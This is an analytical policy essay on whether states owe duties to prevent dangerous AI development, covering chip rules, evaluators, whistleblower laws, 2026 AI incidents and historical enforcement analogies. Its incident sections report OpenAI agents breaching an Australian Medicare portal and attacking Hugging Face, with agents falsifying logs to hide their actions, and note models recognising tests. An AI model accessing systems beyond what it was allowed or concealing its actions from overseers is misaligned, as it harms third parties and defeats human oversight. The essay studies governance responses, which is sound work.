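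A rule published on 19 November 2026 goes further in some respects. It requires suppliers to get a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will give large amounts of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power, which is about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that the government will presume knowledge if the data centre refuses to say who its customers are and the supplier cannot resolve the doubt.

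That presumption would be valuable in a safety rule, because it removes the advantage of not asking. But the November rule would not stop an American laboratory from training a system it could not contain, and it might block a harmless Chinese project. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the same agency had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power.

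Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) argues that states may owe a duty of due diligence under international law, which they could fulfil by regulating cloud companies, including how they check customers. It does not claim that the companies themselves owe a general duty of this kind. The rules would be stricter when the harm is more severe or more likely, and when the provider knows more, has more control over the infrastructure or has more leverage over the customer. They could require providers to keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in specific cases.

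Luo writes about hostile influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance. Extending the framework to careless training is reasonable, because a state already has a strong claim to regulate what happens in data centres on its territory. The framework is less useful to a state with no data centres.

Any such rules would need penalties. Egan and Heim recall that American banks largely ignored a reporting law for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

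### Outside evaluators

An evaluator may be the only outsider to see a model try to escape during a test, and its contract usually determines whom it can tell. In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR said this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The arrangement may have improved METR's evidence, but it also gave OpenAI control over publication.

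*Tarasoff* suggests that confidentiality should sometimes give way when there is a serious danger. However, the judgment concerned therapists, and no general rule requires AI evaluators to warn the public. An evaluator that broke its contract by doing so could be sued and lose access to future models. It would have to rely on a court refusing to enforce the contract on public policy grounds.

Evaluators could negotiate a contract in advance that keeps trade secrets confidential but lets them report specified findings, such as a failed containment test, to a named authority within a day. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but a training run could be over by then. A shorter deadline would be safer, even if it gave the laboratory less time to correct mistakes in the evaluator's work.

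A government evaluator may not have the power to act on its findings either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework that would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate a model before its release. CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation was not finished by the deadline. Like conditions on market access, a test before release would miss dangers that arise during training.

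### Insurers and investors

An insurer can refuse cover, charge more for it or make it conditional on independent tests. No general law obliges insurers to use that power to protect strangers. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Such exclusions would protect the insurers from losses but would not necessarily make any laboratory more careful.

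Insurers are most useful for harms they can price. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that they are already trying out cover for losses from chatbot errors. Private insurers may carry part of the risk of nuclear accidents, but governments often have to cover losses above a ceiling. Losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed what any private company can pay. The laboratory would then have little reason to buy full cover, since it would be bankrupt anyway. An insurer's refusal to cover the laboratory would stop a training run only if the law required insurance, as it does for nuclear plants in many countries.

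Investors can withhold new money or make it conditional on safety tests, but a laboratory with many other willing investors can ignore one that objects. A large shareholder may also have a seat on the board or a contractual right to information. The UN's human rights office thinks the Guiding Principles apply even to minority shareholdings, but a fund manager's binding duties are mainly to the people whose money it manages.

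The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that an investor's warning can strongly influence officials. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned of a flaw in the models' safeguards before the order, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes, Fortune (2026) reported.

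It's hard to know how much Amazon's warning contributed to this. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions reported fears about Chinese access to the model. Amazon's motives are unclear too, since it risked damaging a company in which it had invested heavily. Amazon also could not control what the government did with its warning.

### Employees

Employees may be the only people who know both the test results and their managers' decisions. They also risk the most by speaking out, since they could lose their jobs, their shares and possibly their right to live in the country.

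Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some employees who report dangers at AI developers. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers may not punish or silence certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk is creating a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and who report it. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

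The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, not a cloud provider's technician or an outside evaluator. It also would not protect an employee who sent the failed tests to the small state in the example or to a newspaper. The law therefore helps outside states only when American authorities decide to pass on what they learn.

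The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders and suppliers' staff as well as employees. They can report directly to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there are reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. If a company later dismisses a whistleblower, it has to prove that it had another reason.

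European law is broader in these respects, but the report must concern a breach of EU law. A reckless training run might not count if the company never intended to offer the model in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco would also struggle to rely on European protection against an American employer. Neither law creates a general duty to speak.

Some employees have tried to influence policy without revealing secrets. On 28 July 2026, staff from the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist,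 Jakub Pachocki.

According to the statement quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This makes the statement more useful as evidence than as a safeguard. Governments can no longer easily claim that only the industry's critics want the means to slow it down, but the signatories did not promise to report a dangerous run or to refuse to work on one.

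A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Some may have just wanted privacy. Still, if nearly a quarter withheld their names from a request that senior executives had also signed, far fewer would probably volunteer to expose their own employer.

### A cloud provider notices the run

Suppose the laboratory in the four-state example rents 50,000 chips for 90 days from a provider whose data centre is in the market state. The provider can see that the job is very large, and the network layout suggests training. Neither fact is alarming by itself. Then a laboratory engineer asks for stronger network isolation and attaches a summary of the failed containment tests.

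The provider now has actual knowledge, but probably no clear legal duty to warn anyone. An ordinary customer contract is unlikely to count as a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*, and the provider cannot identify the victims. A better argument is that the provider would itself be careless if it kept supplying the machines. Common-law courts can hold someone liable for lending a car to an obviously drunk driver. That rule developed for physical things like cars and guns, so a court would have to extend it to rented computing. A claim for damages would also come only after the harm.

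Under the Guiding Principles, the provider should use its leverage. It could begin by asking the laboratory for the full results and a short delay. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, three idle days would cost $7.2 million. Developers save their progress regularly, so a pause would not normally destroy completed work. The provider should pause only the training run, because suspending the laboratory's whole account could do much more harm if hospitals used its finished models through the same account.

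If the laboratory refuses, the provider must decide whether to tell a government. American law permits but does not require a cloud company to disclose a customer's files to American authorities if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A provider elsewhere would have to check its own country's law. It might also be hard to show that a system still in training had already created an emergency.

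Warning the host government might achieve nothing, because that government knows about the tests and has allowed the run. The market state is the better one to warn, because any duty it has to prevent harm covers the data centre on its territory. Once the provider reports the tests, the market state can no longer say it did not know. It could order a pause, which would also give the provider a better defence if the laboratory sued for breach of contract.

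The laboratory might then move the run to another provider. Warning competitors directly could raise antitrust problems and reveal confidential information, so the market state's government should send the warning. If that government has no power to order a pause or share the information, the provider can still suspend the run under its own contract, but it would bear the legal risk itself.

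## What outside governments knew and did in 2026

In the last example, a cloud provider warns the market state before the dangerous training has done any harm. But in June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government heard about it from OpenAI almost twelve weeks later. A duty to act can't begin until a state knows, or ought to know, of a danger, so the case for such a duty depends partly on how often outsiders get a timely warning.

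### The general warnings

Every government could read the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from over 30 countries. It concluded that existing systems could not permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also warned that models had become better at recognising tests, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability. Experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

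Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer to most versions of the question was 5%, but more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%.

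These figures are several years old. Both groups in the tournament thought an AI system was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google did so in July of that year. The people who gave the lowest estimates of the danger had underestimated AI progress, though this does not prove that they were wrong about the danger.

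This evidence probably meets the lowest legal threshold, the "plausible indications of potential risks" that a state exercising due diligence may not disregard. The gap between the forecasts matters less here than it seems to, because even a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people means about 30 million expected deaths.

The evidence is weaker proof of a *serious risk*, the condition that triggered Serbia's duty to prevent genocide. The leaders in Belgrade knew which army posed the risk and which town's people faced it. A supplier state cannot learn from a forecast for the year 2100 which laboratory to worry about, or when. The forecasts are even weaker evidence of the imminent peril that a plea of necessity requires.

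Some of the developers' own warnings are more specific. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. That warning identified the system, the danger and the company responsible. By contrast, the one-sentence statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, gave governments little information about any particular system. If a developer stated publicly before a training run that it could not rule out the system escaping containment, outside states would have good evidence of a serious risk. In the summer of 2026, they learned of the danger only after the systems had got out.

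### The incidents and who knew about them

OpenAI was responsible for the two best-documented incidents. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. The earlier breach affected a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, run by the agency Services Australia.

The Australian dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and press coverage.

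| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on the Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
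| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |
| 23 November | The government releases its correspondence |

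Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack within days, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Any government that followed the news could have known by August that a leading developer had lost control of its agents during a test.

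Australia learned of the Medicare breach partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its training records after that attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might never have been discovered if the company had not sent its email. By then, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

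The email arrived about 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days, and a legal duty to report at once would have removed that part of the delay. The duty would not necessarily have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. Shortening that period would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely while they were working.

Kwon said that OpenAI had waited to contact anyone because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to give early warning even with partial information. Early warning is the right approach for stopping harm, but it gives a foreign government weaker grounds for acting against someone else. Services Australia took five days to confirm the weakness, even though OpenAI's email was specific and came from the company responsible. A government that learned about a training run due to start in three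 days might have to decide whether to act before it could check anything.

Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its national cyber security officials did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The correspondence also shows that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

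Those nine days matter for any duty based on knowledge because Services Australia is part of the state. A court could well find that Australia knew of the danger from 11 September at the latest, more than a week before its prime minister's office did. States that accept a duty to respond would need a contact point that developers know about and that someone monitors at weekends.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests that went back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The company told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving the country's government websites.

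### Why Australia had little to claim against the United States

Australia does not appear to have accused the United States of breaking international law. Its public complaints were about OpenAI, and it was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Labor MP Jo Briskey, who chairs the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", though her remark is not a committee finding. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. Information Age reported that by 1 December the affair had also strengthened the case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

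In some ways Australia was better placed to complain than the states in the four-state example. The breach had already happened, so Article 14 raised no timing problem. The portal belonged to Australia's own government, so Australia could claim to be an injured state without relying on an obligation owed to everyone.

It would still have struggled to show that the United States had done anything wrong. The agent belonged to a private company, and there is no public evidence that American officials knew about the breach in June or had ignored a warning of something like it. The harm was also probably well below the threshold in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

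A second breach of the same kind might be easier to blame on the host state. The American government can no longer say it has no reason to expect agents to escape from tests and enter foreign computers. If it left precautions entirely to the companies and an agent then shut down a hospital abroad, a claimant could argue that the events of 2026 were plausible indications of risk and that the government had disregarded them.

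Australia also had political reasons to be careful. The Straits Times noted that the Labor government wants American AI companies to invest in the country. OpenAI had apologised, called the breaches accidental and said it would support mandatory reporting, which left Australia with little reason to start a dispute with the United States, its main ally.

Australia was an outside state, but its inquiry probably still helped other countries. The hearing and the tabled correspondence put OpenAI's admissions and the dates on the public record, where any government can use them. Australia did this without imposing sanctions or accusing Washington of anything.

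### Responses in Europe and at the United Nations

On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and in late August it sent information requests. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a developer of such a model to hand over documents, and it can fine a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

This is a much better way to learn about danger than an inbox for public tip-offs, but officials have to know enough to ask the right question. A developer could also dispute a request about a system it uses only internally, because the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place those models on the European market. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

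On 23 September, two days after the leaders of Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier AI, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks, the Associated Press reported. The briefing created no legal obligation, but it may matter in a later dispute because the Council's members could not plausibly claim they were unaware of the risks after hearing about them directly from the companies.

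### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most concrete response came from the two main host states. In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

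The two governments published slightly different versions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". The American text also uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". The agreement leaves larger matters open. The White House gave no date for the channel to start working, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

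Specialists interviewed by VOA disagreed about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one when an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. If an American agent had entered a Chinese health portal as OpenAI's agent entered Australia's, Triolo's threshold would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not.

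Chan's threshold would spare officials many minor alerts, but it would also hide the incidents that give outsiders the earliest evidence that a developer cannot control its systems. A sensible compromise would be to report serious harm immediately and summarize smaller breaches regularly, so the other government could see whether they were becoming more common.

A government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious ones. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified unless it fitted another part of the definition, so even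 with a working channel between the two countries, there might have been no report to pass on.

Triolo also said that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A detailed alert could reveal a weakness in the developer's security or how far its research had advanced. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Alerts should make this distinction because a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its hospital network needs to know quickly whether it is under attack, although it would have to take the other government's word for it.

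Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major military actions.

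Both governments kept competing throughout. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and that Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

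For other countries, the main weakness of the channel is that only the United States and China belong to it. Neither government's announcement gives Australia, or the small state in the example, a right to receive an alert. No treaty requires governments to notify other countries of AI accidents, as the treaty adopted after the Chernobyl disaster does for nuclear accidents. A third country would have to hope that Washington or Beijing passed the warning on, or that the developer contacted the right office.

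### Accidents that companies chose to disclose

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing what it called billions of evaluation and training runs. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search for similar incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips to go through some 50 petabytes of data. The search covered testing back to November 2025. Information Age reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

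No outside government could have done this work, because the records belong to OpenAI. A small state would also struggle to pay for it, since $500,000 a day is more than $180 million a year. This weakens any claim that Australia *should* have known about the breach in June. Australia might fairly be expected to secure its websites and read its security mail, but not to reconstruct what a model in another country did during a test.

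Relying on company disclosure also makes it hard to compare developers. OpenAI's long list of incidents may mean that its agents caused more of them or that it looked harder. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar cases there, but the value of that answer depended on how thoroughly it had searched. A duty to act only on dangers that companies disclose would fall hardest on the most open companies and give the others a reason not to look for them.

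The incidents of 2026 provide even less evidence about deliberate concealment. The agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity, but the company that ran them later investigated and published a report. A government training a system in secret would not notify the countries at risk. Outsiders would have to notice its chip purchases or electricity use, or hear from a spy or an employee, and even then they might not learn what the system could do. In the four-state example, the outside states already have the results of the failed containment tests. Australia had nothing comparable before OpenAI's agent reached its portal, although OpenAI was willing to admit the breach once it found it.

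## How similar duties have been enforced elsewhere

Australia heard about the Medicare breach too late to do much about it. But even an early warning achieves nothing if the governments that receive it don't act, and sceptics expect them not to, since nobody punishes an outside state for inaction. Governments have accepted comparable duties over genocide, weapons, reactor accidents and pollution. In each field, we can check what outside states had promised, whether they could see the violation, what they did about it and what followed.

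### Rwanda and the cut in the UN force

By 1994 all five permanent members of the Security Council had joined the Genocide Convention, which commits its parties to preventing genocide. No court had yet decided whether that commitment covered genocide in another country.

There were warnings before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. In August 1993 the UN published a report by its investigator Waly Bacre Ndiaye that described massacres there and discussed whether the attacks on the Tutsi minority might amount to genocide. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant in the Interahamwe, a militia of Hutu extremists. The informant had orders to register every Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that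 Belgium would withdraw its troops.

UN headquarters would not let Dallaire raid the militia's arms cache because it thought his Security Council mandate did not allow it. The independent inquiry that the UN commissioned in 1999 accepted this reading, but it found no evidence that officials had told the Council how dangerous that gap in the mandate was.

The mass killing began after a plane crash killed Rwanda's president on 6 April. Ten Belgian peacekeepers were among the first victims, and Belgium withdrew its battalion, as the militia had planned. According to the United Nations' *Historical Background*, the Secretary-General gave the Security Council three options on 20 April: send several thousand reinforcements, keep 270 soldiers to mediate, or withdraw completely. The force still had about 1,700 troops and observers at the time.

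The next day, in *Resolution 912* (1994), the Council condemned the violence and cut the force to 270. According to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting (1994), one delegation doubted that anyone could raise a larger force immediately, but rejected complete withdrawal as "defeatist".

By the end of April, some estimates put the death toll at 200,000. On 17 May the Council reversed its decision and authorised 5,500 troops, but most governments offered none. Ghana had soldiers ready, but they had to wait for other countries to supply armoured vehicles. The full force arrived months later, after the genocide had ended. The inquiry estimated that about 800,000 people had died. Its chairman, the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, told the Council in April 2000 that it could have prevented at least some of the tragedy, according to a United Nations press release.

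Rwanda suggests that the legal duty to prevent genocide may not change what outsiders do. No permanent member of the Security Council vetoed a stronger force, and television was showing the bodies while the Council debated. The duty did affect what governments said, since avoiding the word "genocide" was easier than sending troops. American officials were cautious about using the word, and some Council members refused to put it in the resolution that enlarged the force.

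### The promise of 2005, Libya and Syria

The responsibility to protect was meant to prevent another genocide like the one in Rwanda. At the UN World Summit in September 2005, governments agreed that each state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if a state was "manifestly failing" to do so and peaceful means were inadequate.

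This wording commits outside states to very little, because a government can be prepared to act and still decide not to. The weak commitment was deliberate. John Bolton, then the American ambassador to the UN, had written to other delegations that the United States would not accept a legal obligation to intervene. In 2001, the commission that devised the concept had also proposed that permanent members of the Security Council should not veto action against atrocities unless their own vital interests were at stake, but the summit dropped the proposal.

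Six years later the Council acted quickly in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March 2011, about a month after protests began, it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five, including Russia and China, abstained. Air strikes began two days later. They stopped the advance on Benghazi, but NATO continued its campaign until rebels had killed Gaddafi in October. Russia and China complained that NATO had overthrown a government under a mandate to protect civilians. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee also concluded that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change, and that Britain had not properly assessed the threat to civilians.

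Syria's government was shooting protesters in the same year. On 4 October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that merely condemned the violence and raised the possibility of further measures. By 2023, Russia had vetoed more than 15 draft resolutions on Syria. The UN human rights office estimates that the war killed over 306,000 civilians in its first ten years.

Outside states had made the same promise about Libya and Syria and could see what was happening in both. The cases differed because Russia protected Syria with its Security Council veto. Russia cited the intervention in Libya to justify this, but it also had a naval base in Syria and a long alliance with the government, so it might have used its veto anyway. The Libyan precedent matters for AI because a coalition that used a safety mandate to weaken a rival's industry would probably find it harder to get another mandate.

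The vetoes did not prevent every response. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, and in December 2016 the General Assembly created a body to collect evidence for future trials. In January 2022 a German court sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer, Anwar Raslan, to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity. The war continued despite these measures, and rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

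### What the courts achieved

Bosnia went to court before the Srebrenica massacre. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) recalls that in April 1993, and again that September, the Court ordered the government in Belgrade to ensure that armed groups under its influence did not commit genocide. The massacre happened 27 months after the first order, and the Court did not issue its final judgment until almost 14 years after Bosnia sued.

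The ICJ declared that Serbia had broken the law by failing to prevent genocide, and treated that declaration as the remedy. The judges decided by thirteen votes to two that compensation was not appropriate. According to a summary in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, the lawyer Andrea Gattini found their reasoning contradictory and thought they could have justified paying the victims' heirs.

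The Court also ordered Serbia to hand over Ratko Mladić, the general accused of directing the killing. Serbia did so in May 2011, more than four years later. The European Union had made Serbia's progress towards membership depend on cooperation with the war crimes tribunal, and that condition probably influenced the government more than the judgment did.

Dutch judges later allowed partial compensation for a failure to protect, even though nobody could prove that better conduct would have saved the victims. Dutch peacekeepers had sent some 350 men out of their base near Srebrenica, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of survival if they had stayed, and held the Netherlands liable for 10% of their relatives' losses. On the same reasoning, a market state that had a one in ten chance of stopping a disastrous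 training run might owe a tenth of the damage. But the Dutch case involved soldiers who physically controlled a base, and the court applied Dutch law, whereas the ICJ required proof that Serbia's efforts would have worked before it would order compensation.

The judgment against Myanmar came nine years after the army's campaign began, and Myanmar has had little time to comply. Outlook India's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingya, Cites 10,000 Deaths* reports the Court's finding that the army killed around 10,000 Rohingya in 2017. More than 700,000 others fled to Bangladesh. The Court ordered Myanmar to let the refugees return safely, but Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) says that the army is still committing serious crimes against the Rohingya who stayed. The Arakan Army, a rebel group that also represses the Rohingya, now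 controls most of their home state, so even a willing government could not organise the refugees' return by itself.

If Myanmar refuses to comply with the judgment, The Gambia can ask the Security Council to enforce it. Human Rights Watch notes that the Council has never used that power. The General Assembly can only recommend compliance, and individual governments can press Myanmar if they choose.

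The case has had more effect on other states. Eleven countries intervened on how to interpret parts of the Genocide Convention, and the Court's interpretation of those parts now binds them. According to Mail & Guardian, the judges also accepted that an army can have a genuine military aim and still intend genocide, which bears directly on South Africa's case against Israel. The International Bar Association's *ICJ hears Rohingya genocide allegations in case expected to set legal precedent* (2026) says the 2022 ruling on standing opened the way for South Africa's case. South Africa sued in December 2023, and Israel's last scheduled written submission is not due until May 2029.

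Human Rights Watch reports that American officials tried to pressure the ICJ over the legal threshold for genocide before the Myanmar judgment. This suggests that governments think the Court's rulings make a difference.

### North Korea's bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what its members may supply to others, but it does not oblige them to stop a member that builds a bomb. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its decision one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it said it was leaving and said it needed to give only one more day's notice.

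Other members disputed this, but the Security Council imposed no penalty for the withdrawal. It ordered trade sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. From then on, outside states had a specific legal duty to block listed goods. The Council also called on them to inspect cargo, but did not make inspections compulsory until March 2016. By September 2017 North Korea had carried out five more tests. Earthquake sensors around the world recorded all six, so nobody could reasonably deny that they had happened.

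The sanctions became severe in 2017, when the UN Security Council banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of refined oil. Chinese customs data showed that imports from North Korea, which had sold most of its exports to China, fell by almost 90% in 2018. But by then North Korea already had a working nuclear bomb. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

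Support for the sanctions later weakened. Russia began buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, which the sanctions prohibited. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that reported on violations. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members voted for renewal, and China abstained. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate.

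States still had all their duties to enforce the sanctions after Russia's veto, but the veto had removed the body that told other governments who was violating them. A similar arrangement for AI would need inspectors whose work does not depend on regular Security Council votes, because both leading host states have a veto there.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of violating it may call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but is not required to do either.

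The Soviet Union helped draft the ban on biological weapons and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The United States suspected the truth and asked Moscow about it in 1980, but it could not inspect the site, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the UN Security Council.

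In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected and told Britain much that the accident alone could not prove. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow privately, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. AI laboratories could make both arguments against inspections today.

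Russia made the only formal complaint to the Council, in October 2022. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and proposed a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and ten members abstained. Most governments had found the evidence unconvincing at a special meeting weeks earlier. Without a trusted inspectorate, such accusations are hard to prove or to refute conclusively.

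Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria had not joined the convention when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus on 21 August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and within weeks Syria agreed to join the convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships took away the last of them in June 2014, and their destruction ended in January 2016.

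But Syria had hidden part of its programme. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a year later a chlorine attack on Douma killed 43. Investigators blamed the Syrian government for both. Russia vetoed UN sanctions and ended the joint investigation that had identified the culprits in 2017. The United States bombed Syrian sites after both attacks, joined by Britain and France the second time. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

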